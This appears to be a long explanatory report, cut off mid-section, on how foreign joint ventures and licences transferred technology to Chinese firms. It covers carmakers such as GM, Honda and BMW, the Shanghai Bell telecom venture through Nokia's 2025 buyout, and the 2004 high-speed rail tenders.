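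Still, about 73% of the people who left the ventures for Chinese carmakers joined companies other than the Chinese partner. A foreign firm that controlled the board and kept every patent would still have lost engineers to competitors. At least some would have left even if it had owned the whole factory.

### Beyond the car industry

Cars might be a special case, but *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) covers joint ventures in all manufacturing industries from 1998 to 2007. It matches the commerce ministry's list of ventures with company accounts and patent applications.

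Jiang and colleagues compared each Chinese partner's performance before and after it formed a venture, and set the change against that of firms that never had a foreign partner. They did this because foreign investors tended to choose partners that were already larger and more productive and that applied for more patents, so a simple comparison would have overstated the ventures' effect. After forming a venture, the Chinese partner's productivity, meaning its output for a given amount of labour and capital, rose by about 7% relative to those firms, and its patent applications rose by about 5%. A second method, which allows the effect to differ between firms and years, gave a 15% rise in productivity and about the same rise in patent applications as the first.

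The gains were larger for small, young and private partners, and shrank as the government's stake in the partner grew. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the productivity gain disappeared once the state owned around 40%. The margin of error is wide, but the results suggest that a state-linked partner learns less than a private one would.

Knowledge also spread to companies outside the ventures. Before China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, a one-percentage-point rise in joint ventures' share of an industry's sales was associated with a rise of about 0.9% in the productivity of Chinese firms in that industry. In later years the figure was about 1.5%. Knowledge therefore spread faster as China removed many of its joint venture requirements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that foreign firms brought better technology once they trusted China's rules more. They found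 that neither tariff cuts nor privatisation explained the increase, but so much else changed in China in those years that the explanation remains uncertain.

By their rough calculation, this spread within industries accounts for about 5% of Chinese manufacturers' productivity growth over the decade. A summary of an earlier version, *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (2019), put the figure at around 10% and reported about the same contribution from wholly foreign-owned factories. If that comparison is right, much of the knowledge that reached other Chinese firms would have reached them without joint ventures.

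### How a venture can discourage its Chinese partner

A joint venture can make it easier for the Chinese partner to learn but also give it less reason to. Suppose a state-owned group receives half the profit on every foreign-branded car its venture sells. If the group develops a good car of its own, some buyers will choose it over the venture's car, and the group will lose its half of the profit on those sales. A Chinese firm without a foreign partner doesn't face this loss.

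*Joint ventures and technology adoption* (Howell, 2018) tested which of these effects was stronger in the car industry. China had introduced fuel economy standards, which carmakers could meet by adopting better technology or by selling lower-quality cars. Firms with joint ventures lowered the quality and price of their cars relative to firms without them. They had more access to foreign technology but were less inclined to pay for an upgrade.

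The timing of the partners' own brands fits her explanation. SAIC launched its Roewe brand in 2006, more than twenty years after it formed a joint venture with Volkswagen. FAW launched Besturn the same year, and Dongfeng, another state-owned group, sold its first own-brand car in 2009. All three came after the central government announced in 2004 that it wanted Chinese brands.

Howell's result and the finding that partners learned from their ventures can both be true, because a company can copy its partner's strengths and still invest too little. The two studies measured different things. Bai and colleagues removed each car's overall quality before they checked whether partners' cars had similar strengths and weaknesses. If comfortable profits had made FAW careless about all its cars, their method would have missed that and shown only that FAW's cars were good and bad at the same things as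 Toyota's. Howell studied what firms did when a new rule forced them to either spend money or sell a worse car.

The broader gains that Jiang and colleagues found are also compatible with Howell's result. They averaged the gains over thousands of manufacturers, and the gains were weakest among large, old, state-owned partners, like the Chinese partners in the car industry.

### The dispute over coercion

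None of these studies can show whether foreign firms shared their knowledge willingly, a question that became the subject of a trade war. Section 301 of the US Trade Act allows the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, to investigate unfair practices abroad and respond with tariffs. In a 2018 report, the Trade Representative described forced transfer through ownership restrictions as a key part of how China acquired technology. The Trump administration then used the issue to justify tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. The European Union complained to the WTO the same year that Chinese rules restricted European companies' control over their own technology. China's government denied forcing any transfers and said companies had agreed to them in voluntary contracts.

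Proof is hard to find partly because of how the policy worked. WTO rules bar governments from openly demanding technology in return for market access. According to Bai and colleagues, China therefore relied mostly on caps on foreign ownership. The Chinese partner could then ask for technology during negotiations, so no official had to put a demand in writing.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as force. A carmaker could have stayed out of China, and those that entered presumably thought the market was worth more than the know-how they would give up. Wolfgang Keller, one of Jiang's co-authors, leaned towards this view in an email quoted in Coalition for Prosperous America's *Study Shows Big Benefits to Chinese Companies From Joint Ventures*. He thought the American claims were exaggerated and said one could argue that the size of the Chinese market made up for China's more aggressive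 efforts to learn. The opposing argument is that China had accepted the WTO's rules when it joined, so it was demanding know-how from foreign firms in return for access it had already promised on other terms.

A company may voluntarily agree to a joint venture that harms its home country, because it counts its own profit and can ignore the harm to other firms at home when Chinese competitors catch up. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) modeled this problem and found that joint ventures helped large American firms at the expense of small firms and workers' real wages. In the model, a ban on joint ventures from 1999 would have raised US welfare by 1.2%, though this estimate depends on how quickly knowledge spreads in the model.

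Ending forced technology transfer was at the top of the American list when the United States and China negotiated in January 2019, according to The Monkey Cage's *U.S. trade negotiators want to end China's forced tech transfers* (2019). China passed the Foreign Investment Law two months later. Article 22 of the law bans officials from forcing transfer and provides for technology cooperation on voluntary, commercial terms that the investors settle between themselves. It does not address the movement of engineers between firms, which Bai and colleagues' figures suggest was an important route for technology to reach Chinese firms.

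Before the ban, 21% of the 434 respondents to the American Chamber of Commerce's 2018 survey of companies in China, which Bai and colleagues cite, said they had faced pressure to transfer technology. The share was 44% in aerospace and 41% in chemicals. The survey could not include firms that had stayed out of China because of such demands, and it came too early to show whether Article 22 made a difference. Fewer new investors had to deal with a partner by then anyway. Equity joint ventures fell from 43% of foreign investment in China in 1997 to 19% in 2012, while wholly foreign-owned companies rose from 36% to 77%.

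## What carmakers did when China lifted its ownership caps

Most new foreign investors in China had stopped taking partners by 2012, but carmakers could not do the same until the government lifted their ownership cap in stages between 2018 and 2022. The change tests whether carmakers had shared ownership only because the law required it. If so, they should have bought out their partners or built their own plants as soon as they could. Some built new operations without a partner, but most kept their stakes in existing ventures. General Motors and Honda even renewed theirs in 2026, after their sales in China had collapsed.

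### The timetable

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced the reform on 17 April 2018, during a trade dispute with the United States. According to Xinhua's *China to phase out share-holding limits for foreign investors in manufacturing sectors* (2018), the cap would end in 2018 for special-purpose vehicles and "new energy" vehicles (mainly electric cars and plug-in hybrids), in 2020 for commercial vehicles, and in 2022 for passenger cars. The government soon added the 2020 and 2022 dates to its negative list, the list of industries in which it restricts foreign investment, according to Clifford Chance's *China eases restrictions on foreign investment* (2018).

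According to the law firm CMS, a second rule limited a foreign investor to two joint ventures for the same type of vehicle. It ended on 1 January 2022, along with the last part of the cap.

The reform let foreign firms hold larger stakes, but it did not require Chinese partners to sell. A law firm therefore expected newcomers to benefit most, in a note published by Conventus Law (2018) two weeks after the announcement. A newcomer could choose its structure freely, while an established carmaker had years left on its contract and only half owned its factories.

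Foreign carmakers' position in China worsened over the same years, so the test is not a clean one. Gasgoo's *Auto Joint Ventures in China Seek a New Way Forward* (2026) estimates that joint venture brands held 60% to 70% of the market less than a decade ago and about 30% in 2025. A carmaker that decided in 2026 to keep its partner was responding to this decline as well as to the new law. The Chinese government also had less reason to defend the cap by then. Stanford SCCEI's *How Much Do China's Joint Venture Requirements Promote Knowledge Transfers*, a summary of Bai and colleagues' research, concludes that removing the requirement may do little to slow the flow of knowledge to Chinese carmakers.

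The main responses were these:

| Plant or venture | Foreign share before | Foreign share after | What the foreign firm did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai | No venture | 100% | Built a new plant, which opened in 2019 |
| Volkswagen Anhui | 50% | 75% | Took control of an electric car venture in 2020 |
| BMW Brilliance | 50% | 75% | Paid €3.7 billion in 2022 and extended the contract to 2040 |
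| Toyota's Lexus plant, Shanghai | No venture | 100% | Announced a new plant in 2025 |
| SAIC Volkswagen | 50% | 50% | Renewed in 2024, to 2040 |
| GAC Honda | 50% | 50% | Renewed in 2026, to 2038 |
| SAIC-GM | 50% | 50% | Renewed in 2026, to 2047 |

### Firms that took control

Tesla was the clearest case of a carmaker that operated without a Chinese partner once the law allowed it. WardsAuto (2026), an American trade publication, credits the 2018 change with allowing Tesla to build its wholly owned factory in Shanghai, which started production in December 2019. Tesla had no Chinese partner to buy out, so its only cost of full ownership was the factory itself.

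Toyota and Volkswagen each sought control of a new business while keeping their older joint ventures. Toyota wanted full ownership of a new plant for Lexus, its luxury brand, but kept its old venture with FAW. In 2020, Volkswagen took 75% of its young electric car venture in Anhui province, which it could do because China had already lifted the cap for electric cars. It left its shares in the ventures with SAIC and FAW unchanged. Both companies evidently valued control and had the money to pay for it, but they did not seek it in the ventures that made most of their cars.

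BMW is the exception, because it bought control of a large, established venture with Brilliance China, a carmaker listed in Hong Kong. In October 2018 BMW announced that it would pay €3.6 billion for another 25% of the venture. Brilliance China's shareholders approved the sale at a special meeting in January 2019, and BMW Group's *Milestone in the expansion of BMW Brilliance Automotive* (2019) reports that about 63% of those represented voted in favour. The venture makes cars with combustion engines, so BMW then had to wait for the cap on passenger cars to end. The Chinese authorities issued the new business licence on 11 February 2022, and Waldersee's *BMW receives license to take 75% stake in China joint venture* (2022) puts the final price at €3.7 billion. At that price the whole venture was worth about €14.8 billion.

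BMW's 75% stake, unlike a 51% stake, also exceeds the two-thirds majority that the Company Law requires to approve a merger or change the articles of association. Brilliance can therefore no longer block these decisions, unless the partners have agreed on a higher threshold.

Control also let BMW include all of the venture's revenue and cash flow in its own accounts. FAW defended its majority in Changchun for the same reason. Business Post's *BMW receives license to take 75 per cent stake* reports that BMW expected about €5 billion of additional free cash flow and a one-off revaluation gain of €7 billion to €8 billion. These amounts make €3.7 billion look like a good price, although the revaluation gain brought in no cash.

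Even so, BMW kept Brilliance as a partner with a 25% stake, and an extension of the venture's contract to 2040 took effect the day BMW gained control.

### General Motors and Honda renew

General Motors and SAIC signed the renewal of their joint venture, SAIC-GM, in Shanghai on 5 August 2026, a year before it was due. The venture may now continue until 2047, and its ownership split did not change. *GM renews China joint venture with SAIC for 20 years after restructuring* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Standard, and WardsAuto, which cites the company's press release, both describe the extended venture as 50-50.

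General Motors had strong reasons to reconsider its joint venture with SAIC. It earned about $2 billion a year in China between 2014 and 2018, according to EFE's *General Motors renueva por 20 años su asociación con la china SAIC*, and its market share fell from 14.9% in 2015 to 6.8% in mid-2026. In December 2024 it told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2024) that it would write down its stakes in its Chinese ventures by $2.6 billion to $2.9 billion. It also expected about $2.7 billion in further losses from a restructuring of SAIC-GM that included plant closures. Neither charge involved a cash payment.

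General Motors' business in China has recovered less than headlines suggest. Virginia Business reports that the company's loss there shrank from $4.41 billion in 2024 to $316 million in 2025. The Standard reports several consecutive quarterly profits since the restructuring, most recently $83 million in the second quarter of 2026. Those profits must exclude restructuring charges, because General Motors reported a $513 million loss in China for the last quarter of 2025.

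The venture that General Motors renewed, SAIC-GM, also sells far fewer cars than the company's total for China suggests. General Motors counts 1.88 million vehicles sold there in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, but its *Form 10-K* for 2025 attributes only 512,000 of them to SAIC-GM, down from 870,000 two years earlier. The other 1.37 million, nearly three quarters of the total, came from SAIC-GM-Wuling, a separate venture in which General Motors is a minority shareholder with 44%. SAIC owns 50.1% and Guangxi Automobile Group the rest.

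The new agreement changes SAIC-GM's operations more than its ownership. The venture will stop selling Chevrolets in China and concentrate on Buick and Cadillac, with at least 30 new electric or hybrid models by 2030. According to the Shanghai government's *SAIC Motor, GM extend partnership through 2047* (2026), both shareholders will support local teams in leading development of new models and technologies.

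General Motors also gained the right to export Buicks and Cadillacs from China to the Middle East, Africa, South America, Mexico and other parts of Asia, starting in October 2026 with the Buick Electra E7, an electric and hybrid sport utility vehicle. It has no plans to export to the United States, where tariffs and security rules keep Chinese-developed cars out. The exports give idle Chinese factories something to build, but if the venture earns the profit on them, half of it belongs to SAIC, whereas General Motors would keep all the profit on cars from a factory it owned outright.

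Honda's venture with Guangzhou Automobile Group (GAC), another state-owned carmaker, was doing worse. Motorpage's *Honda продолжит сотрудничество с GAC до 2038 года* (2026), from a Russian car website, reports that the venture's sales fell by 55.8% in the first half of 2026, to 68,318 cars. One of its plants closed in July, the same month the partners agreed to extend their contract from 2028 to 2038. GAC keeps 50%. According to Jiji Press' *Honda and GAC extend China joint venture contract until 2038*, Honda has 40% and its Chinese holding company has 10%.

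### Why they kept their partners

The cost of buying control cannot be the whole explanation. General Motors had just told investors that its stake had lost billions in value, so SAIC's shares in their joint venture should have been cheaper than at any time in the previous decade. Outsiders cannot know what SAIC would have asked for them, or whether General Motors made an offer. But control had also become less valuable. General Motors' quarterly profit from all its Chinese ventures was $83 million, so a larger share of one of them would probably have earned it only tens of millions of dollars more.

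Sales trends fit the carmakers' choices better than price does. BMW agreed to buy control in 2018 and completed the purchase after a year in which its deliveries in China had risen by 9%, to 846,237 cars. General Motors and Honda kept equal shares after their sales had fallen by roughly half or more. A company will pay more to control a business that is growing. Three ventures are too few to establish the pattern, though, and weak sales explain why a firm would not buy a larger share but not why it would renew the venture for another ten or twenty years when it could leave.

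A Chinese partner can also refuse to sell. BMW needed the consent of Brilliance China's shareholders, and more than a third of those represented did not vote in favour. Stellantis, the owner of Jeep, announced in 2022 that it would raise its share of a venture with GAC to 75%, but never completed the purchase.

This veto matters less when a contract is about to end. General Motors could have let its contract with SAIC expire in 2027, and Honda its contract with GAC in 2028. Either could then have built a plant alone, as Tesla had, without needing its partner to sell its stake. But they would have had to replace the factories, staff and dealers they already shared, in a market where joint venture factories were standing idle. The partner's power at renewal therefore came more from the cost of starting again than from its votes.

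The companies and Chinese state media prefer technology as the explanation. SAIC-GM's newest vehicle platform, the set of parts its different models share, is the first of its kind that a team in China developed for General Motors. Zhang Xiang, a visiting professor quoted by the state-run Global Times, says SAIC contributes its strengths in electric cars and supply chains, while General Motors contributes overseas sales channels and experience.

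Foreign carmakers now form ventures with Chinese firms even where no Chinese cap applies, which shows that they want Chinese technology. In July 2026 Ford announced a joint venture with Geely to build cars at Ford's plant in Valencia, Spain. Stellantis has a joint venture with the Chinese electric carmaker Leapmotor. That venture had exported more than 100,000 vehicles by February 2026.

But foreign carmakers do not necessarily need their old partners to get Chinese engineering. Ford builds cars in China with Changan but chose Geely for Spain. General Motors' venture developed its driver assistance system with Momenta, a Chinese technology company that sells to carmakers and is not a shareholder in SAIC-GM. Volkswagen obtained software from XPeng in much the same way. A foreign firm can also hire Chinese engineers without a Chinese co-owner. The evidence is therefore strong that Chinese engineering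 attracts foreign carmakers, but much weaker that co-ownership with a state-owned group is the best way to get it. Audi's E5, which uses SAIC technology, is a better example of a partner making a useful contribution.

Political protection is the hardest motive to test. The Shanghai government owns SAIC, so a foreign carmaker that left SAIC would be breaking with the government of the city where it builds cars. The renewal was also useful to Beijing. Global Times' *SAIC-GM's 20-year renewal highlights China's key role in auto innovation* (2026) cites an unnamed expert who presents it as proof that American companies are staying despite Washington's restrictions. General Motors had also told several thousand of its suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains, in case of a political rupture. A company might renew the venture and move its suppliers away from China to stay on good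 terms with both governments, or simply because it wanted cheap factories in China and secure supplies elsewhere.

Tesla's factory shows that a foreign carmaker can operate in China without a state-linked co-owner. But Tesla had no such partner to leave, so its experience is little evidence about the risk of leaving one. The BMW purchase doesn't show that risk either, because Brilliance agreed to sell. Separating the effect of political caution from that of a partner's ordinary bargaining power would require a case in which a foreign carmaker left a healthy venture against its state-owned partner's wishes and then tried to carry on alone in China.

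## Shanghai Bell: a telecom venture with the Chinese state, 1983 to 2025

Shanghai Bell made telephone exchanges and sold them mainly to one of its owners, whereas carmakers in China sold to many buyers. Its Chinese shareholder belonged to the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, which ran the telephone network and chose its equipment. The venture lasted 42 years and had several foreign owners. The last of these, the Finnish company Nokia, bought out its Chinese partner in December 2025. General Motors and Honda instead renewed their ventures in 2026.

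### The founding owners and the System 12

A telephone exchange connects each caller to the right line. By the late 1970s, Western telephone companies were installing computer-controlled exchanges, while China still used electromechanical ones and, in some places, operators who connected calls by hand. According to Tan (2003), in *Telecommunications, Technology and China's Modernization*, China had only 0.3 telephones per 100 people in 1980. It imported its first digital exchange that year from the Japanese company Fujitsu, but the government also wanted to make its own.

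In 1983, the ministry signed a joint venture agreement with Bell Telephone of Belgium, then a subsidiary of the American group ITT and later part of France's Alcatel. China Economic Review's *Foreign switch* names three owners: the Belgian company, the Belgian government and the ministry's industrial arm, the China Postal and Telecommunications Industry Corporation. Gregson (2001), in *Alcatel's Chinese business merges in Alcatel Shanghai Bell*, reports that in 2001 Alcatel held 31.65% and a Belgian state fund for development aid held 8.35%, which leaves 60% for the Chinese partner. The original split is less certain but was probably similar.

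The ministry owned most of the venture but also ran the telephone network that bought its exchanges. If the venture raised the price of an exchange by 100,000 yuan, the network would pay the whole increase, while the ministry's company, with 60% of the shares, would have a claim to only 60,000 yuan of the extra profit. The ministry therefore had reason to keep prices down and welcome other suppliers, so a foreign owner could not count on it to protect the venture from competition.

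The ministry's purchases also gave it a strong position in negotiations. Tan describes a policy of "combining technology transfer with trade", under which Chinese negotiators in the early 1980s linked joint ventures to equipment contracts. An exchange maker that refused to share know-how could lose a specific order, whereas a carmaker might lose access to the Chinese market in general.

Bell Telephone agreed to share the System 12, a digital exchange for public telephone networks. In the book chapter *System-12*, Shen (1999) describes a "comprehensive technology transfer" and reports that China's central government had an important role in finding collaborators and setting up the project. Making such an exchange requires software, custom chips and engineers trained to adapt the system to each local network, so a comprehensive transfer had to go well beyond the kit assembly that Volkswagen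 began with in Shanghai.

The venture did learn to produce some of the software. Its first exports included software tapes that Alcatel's European subsidiaries bought back. These sales show that the work met a European manufacturer's standards, but not how much of the code the Shanghai engineers had designed themselves. By October 1999, the venture had also won a $215 million order to supply Bangladesh with an entire network, including 12 exchanges for 216,000 lines.

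The supply of custom chips depended on governments outside the venture. The United States and its allies coordinated their limits on selling sensitive technology to communist countries through a committee, COCOM. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987), a study for the US Congress, says that over the previous ten years American policy had supported closer relations with China but remained cautious about advanced technology. This is consistent with the claim that COCOM delayed Shanghai Bell's chips, but it does not show how long the factory waited or what it did in the meantime.

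Whatever happened in this case, a body like COCOM could limit a venture even when its partners agreed. The Belgian and Chinese directors could vote unanimously to make a chip in Shanghai and still need an export licence for the technology, as they would under present US export controls.

### From Shanghai Bell to its Chinese competitors

Chinese companies without a foreign partner began to make digital exchanges within a decade of Shanghai Bell's founding. Tan's figures, which are partly his own estimates, show how the market for central office exchanges changed:

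| Share of the Chinese market | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 100% | 89% | 54% | 5% | 0% |
| Joint ventures | 0% | 11% | 36% | 63% | 57% |
| Chinese suppliers | 0% | 0% | 10% | 32% | 43% |

Joint ventures first replaced imports, and Chinese suppliers then took market share from the joint ventures. The most prominent of these suppliers at the end of the 1990s were Huawei, Great Dragon, Datang and Zhongxing (now ZTE). According to China Economic Review, the state had set up companies to win back a substantial part of the market from the joint ventures. The state was therefore both an owner of Shanghai Bell and a sponsor of its competitors.

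The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that knowledge passed from Shanghai Bell to these firms. Shanghai Bell is an obvious source because it had received a whole exchange system early. Its engineers could change jobs, and the technicians who ran its exchanges worked for the telephone network, which also bought from its competitors. But Chinese engineers could also learn from imported exchanges or from the joint ventures of other foreign manufacturers, including Siemens, Ericsson and NEC. *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up* (Mu and Lee, 2005) studies the industry's progress in terms of the spread of knowledge and the division of the market into segments.

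Huawei, by contrast, claimed that it developed its products and technologies independently. It devoted 10% of its revenue and 40% of its staff to research and development, and in 1992 it designed its own custom chip, which improved quality and lowered its costs. Its research spending is evidence of its own effort, but Huawei could also have learned from engineers who trained at the joint ventures.

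Market segmentation probably helped Huawei as much as any borrowed knowledge. It built its sales in rural areas that other suppliers had neglected, and by 1998 it claimed 30% of the domestic market for switching equipment. *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* (Liu and Dalum, 2008) concludes that the poor match between foreign products and domestic needs was a main incentive for Chinese firms to catch up. If so, Shanghai Bell's choice of product also mattered, because its system was built for Western networks and left customers whom other suppliers could serve.

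Huawei also copied the ownership structure that had tied Shanghai Bell to its customers. It founded seven joint ventures for product development with provincial and municipal telecoms bureaux, which gave some local network operators an interest in Huawei's success. This made Shanghai Bell's link to the ministry in Beijing less valuable.

The evidence is strong that Shanghai Bell learned to make the System 12 and that Chinese firms soon competed with it, but much weaker that the first caused the second. The studies of carmakers tracked engineers and suppliers from one firm to another, and a similar count for exchange makers would help settle how much Huawei or Zhongxing benefited from the venture.

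Chinese suppliers' success with one generation of equipment did not immediately carry over to the next. In 2000, when they had 43% of the market for central office exchanges, they supplied only 5% of the base stations and switches for digital mobile networks. Makers without a foreign partner had to catch up again. Tan adds that high-performance routers, which direct internet traffic, were especially slow to move to local production because their software was complex and foreign suppliers were reluctant to share it.

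### A majority of one share

Alcatel took a majority in October 2001, two months before China joined the WTO. Alcatel paid $312 million in cash for the Belgian fund's 8.35% and for 10% plus one share from the Chinese partner, bringing its stake to 50% plus one share. At that price, the whole company was worth about $1.7 billion. The new company, Alcatel Shanghai Bell, absorbed Alcatel's other main businesses in China. Gregson reports that Alcatel promised to more than double its engineers, to 3,500, within three years. The Chinese side gave up its majority but kept almost half of a larger company with more research in China.

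When Nokia acquired Alcatel-Lucent, Alcatel's successor, it inherited the one-share majority in Shanghai Bell. Nokia wanted to combine the venture with its own business in China, but the majority did not let it do so alone. It first signed a memorandum with China Huaxin, the state-linked investment company that by then held the Chinese shares. TelecomTV's *Nokia and China Huaxin sign memorandum of understanding* refers to compensation at fair value as part of the plan. The two businesses operated in effect as one from January 2016 under an interim agreement, but the partners did not sign the final contracts until May 2017.

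Nokia (2017) announced that the combined company, Nokia Shanghai Bell, would have one board and one management team, but not how the partners would divide the board seats. Research would follow Nokia's policies, processes and product plans, which gave Nokia contractual control over the technology regardless of how the shares were split. In return, Nokia made the company its exclusive platform in China for developing new technologies such as 5G, and agreed that the venture would support strategic initiatives of the Chinese government. Because Nokia had committed itself to one partner, it could not make partners compete as Volkswagen could with its two.

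Nokia held one more share than China Huaxin, out of almost seven billion. The Beijing Administration for Market Regulation's *经营者集中简易案件公示表*, a public notice about the later buyout, lists 3,466,289,735 shares for Nokia and 3,466,289,734 for China Huaxin. Nokia could therefore win any shareholder vote that required a simple majority, but not one that required two thirds.

According to the same notice, the two companies controlled the venture jointly until the buyout. In competition law, joint control usually means that each partner can block strategic decisions, such as the budget or the choice of senior managers. The notice does not list China Huaxin's rights, but joint control suggests that it could veto at least some such decisions.

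Nokia nevertheless treated the venture as a subsidiary in its accounts and called China Huaxin the "non-controlling shareholder". This can be correct even if a partner has important vetoes, because control in accounting depends on who directs the activities that determine a company's returns. Owning most of the shares does not by itself establish control. Nokia owned 51% of TD Tech, its venture with Huawei, but did not count it as a subsidiary.

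The extra share thus seems to have helped Nokia consolidate the venture in its accounts and win ordinary shareholder votes. Its control over products came from the contract and its technology. After the buyout, according to MarketBeat, managers told investors that full ownership would give Nokia more operational flexibility and let it align the Chinese business with its global model, which implied that their power had been incomplete.

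### The put and call options

The partners had agreed in 2017 on a way to end the venture. China Huaxin had a put option, which allowed it to transfer its entire stake to Nokia, and Nokia had a call option, which allowed it to buy that stake (Nokia, 2026). Either partner could therefore start the sale without the other's consent, but only Nokia could become the sole owner.

The put option protected China Huaxin from being stuck with half of a company it did not direct, but it also meant Nokia might have to pay at a time it had not chosen. Nokia therefore stopped reporting China Huaxin's stake as another shareholder's interest in the group and recorded a liability instead. It estimated the amount from the expected purchase price and distribution of excess cash, using inputs that included measures of the venture's financial performance. The liability was €487 million at the end of 2024.

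In a 50-50 venture without options like these, a partner that wants to leave must find a buyer or agree on a price with the other partner, who can gain by waiting. The options reduced that problem but did not settle ordinary disputes. If the partners disagreed about a budget, Nokia could threaten to buy the whole company, but that would be an expensive way to resolve a dispute over one year's spending.

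Nokia exercised its call option in 2024. *Nokia Buyout Turns China's First Sino-Foreign Telecom JV Fully Foreign-Owned, Report Says* (Dou, 2025) notes that Nokia and China Huaxin had first reviewed the venture's future ownership together. Even with an agreed right to buy, the purchase took at least eleven months. In November 2025, China Huaxin listed its stake on the Beijing Equity Exchange for 4.1 billion yuan, or $582 million. Nokia already had the option to buy, so the public listing was probably meant to satisfy the rules on selling state assets rather than to attract other buyers.

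The sale closed on 12 December 2025. Nokia paid €501 million, close to both the listing price and its own estimate, and borrowed €399 million to fund the purchase. The venture had earned only 90.5 million yuan on revenue of 4.6 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year. At that rate, the listing price valued the whole company at almost 70 times its annual profit, so Nokia was probably paying more for the venture's assets, including its cash, than for its earnings.

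The options worked, but under easy conditions. China Huaxin had taken part in the review that led to the sale, and by 2025 its ultimate parent had changed to China Poly Group, a conglomerate with interests in trade, property and culture. China Poly had less reason than the old telecoms ministry to care who made China's telephone exchanges. A partner that wanted to keep its stake could have disputed the price or delayed the listing, and this sale does not show how well the call option would have worked against such a partner.

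### After the buyout

Nokia began to shrink the business within months. In August 2026, Fierce Network's *Nokia's China retreat signals bigger bet on AI and optical networks* reported that Nokia would close its Hangzhou research centre and cut 1,600 jobs. Reuters' *Nokia to close almost all sites in mainland China by year end* cites a South China Morning Post report that Nokia would cut most of its staff in mainland China. Nokia confirmed that it was reducing its operations there but gave no details.

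The timing suggests that China Huaxin's vetoes had delayed some of these cuts. Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, linked integrating the Chinese operations to full ownership. But Nokia's business in China had been declining for years, and the company might have closed the sites in 2026 with or without a partner. TechNode reports that Nokia's workforce in Greater China fell from about 13,700 in 2020 to 7,200 in 2025, almost entirely while China Huaxin still owned half the venture.

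A state-linked partner also failed to protect Nokia's sales. In the 1980s, the state could promise orders because the ministry was both the customer and the owner. By 2025, the state could own half of Nokia Shanghai Bell through one group while its telephone companies bought from Huawei and ZTE. According to Asia Times, Nokia will move its remaining Chinese operations into Nokia Shanghai Bell, which will mainly serve existing customers and no longer develop new equipment locally.

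## High-speed trains and nuclear reactors: licences that built competitors

Like Shanghai Bell, foreign makers of trains and reactors sold to the Chinese state. The Ministry of Railways bought China's high-speed trains, and the central government chose its reactor designs. Both obtained foreign technology mostly through licences, which let a firm use another company's design on agreed terms, and only sometimes through joint ventures. Chinese firms later developed their own trains and reactors and offered them for export.

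### One buyer and several sellers

Several foreign companies could supply what China wanted. As with telephone exchanges, a company that refused to share its designs could lose the order and would still face a new Chinese competitor later if another company agreed.

Suppose four foreign firms have equal shares of the world market, and a Chinese competitor would eventually reduce their combined profit by $400 million. The firm that licenses its design bears only $100 million of that loss. If the order and the licence fee earn it $150 million, it gains $50 million by accepting. Each firm therefore has a reason to accept, even though the four together would be $250 million better off if they all refused.

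The railways ministry encouraged this competition. According to *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014), which draws largely on Chinese state media, Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo refused to sell their technology, so the ministry opened talks with Kawasaki Heavy Industries, over the objections of other Japanese companies. Campaigners on the Chinese internet were calling for a boycott of Japanese trains, but the ministry decided that excluding Japan would weaken competition between the bidders. By August 2004, Hitachi was part of Kawasaki's winning consortium, according to The Japan Times' *Japan firms among winners of Chinese high-speed rail upgrade* (2004).

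The reactor contest was similar. Westinghouse, then an American subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, competed with France's Areva and Russia's AtomStroyExport. Industrial Info Resources' *Westinghouse Reactor Deal with China First Lap in $50 Billion Nuclear Program* reports that observers thought Westinghouse might have won because it was willing to transfer more technology than its rivals.

### The 2004 railway tender

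China had been developing its own fast train, the China Star, with a top speed of 270 km/h. Liu Zhijun dropped it after he became railways minister in March 2003. According to a report in the Chinese magazine Caixin, published in English by ChinaFile, experts at a forum that year found a significant gap between the China Star and foreign trains. One attendee called the decision political and said the minister had invited the experts he needed.

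The ministry opened bidding for 200 km/h trains on 17 June 2004. A foreign firm could bid only if it had signed a technology transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer. Barrett reports that it also had to fully transfer key technology, pass on later improvements and let the trains carry a Chinese brand. The Chinese manufacturer eventually had to be able to continue without its foreign partner.

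The Chinese manufacturers belonged to two state-owned groups, CSR and CNR. Kawasaki (2004), Alstom's *From Savigliano to Changchun* (2006) and Bombardier announced the details of their own orders, and Railway Gazette reported those of Siemens, which won its order a year later:

| Seller | Chinese manufacturer | Trains | Where they were built | Contract value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki | Sifang (CSR) | 60 | 3 in Japan, 6 from kits, 51 in China | About ¥140 billion, of which ¥80 billion for Kawasaki |
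| Alstom | Changchun (CNR) | 60 | 3 complete from Alstom, 6 from kits, 51 in China | €620 million |
| Bombardier | Joint venture with CSR | 40 | By the joint venture | About $700 million, of which $382 million for Bombardier |
| Siemens | Tangshan (CNR) | 60 | 3 in Germany, 57 in China | €1.3 billion |

A Bloomberg report quoted by China Digital Times puts the Siemens contract at only €669 million, which may be Siemens's own share of the total.

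Siemens lost the first round after asking for 350 million yuan per train and €390 million for its technology. It also failed to respond to as many as 50 items in the tender. DW's *Germany Loses out in Chinese Railway Upgrade* (2004) reported that the ministry accepted no German bids. In 2005 Siemens returned with a lower price for faster, 300 km/h trains, and according to ChinaFile it cut its technology fee to €80 million. Siemens could walk away from one order, but the ministry had other suppliers and could wait longer.

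Bombardier owned part of the company that built its trains, so it could keep earning from production after it had shared its designs. Kawasaki and Alstom sold designs, parts and finished trains to Chinese factories they did not own. Once those factories had learned to build the trains, they needed Kawasaki and Alstom much less.

*International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes a typical contract, under which foreign and Chinese engineers jointly adapted an existing train to Chinese conditions. The Chinese side received blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training, but not the design principles or the data behind them. To develop a new version, its engineers had to work out for themselves why the train had been designed that way.

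### The quarrel over the CRH380A

CSR's Sifang factory began with the CRH2A, a version of a Japanese Shinkansen train. According to Barrett, CSR ended its cooperation with Kawasaki in 2008 and then built further CRH2 models independently. One of its next trains was the CRH380A, which ran on the new line between Beijing and Shanghai from 2011.

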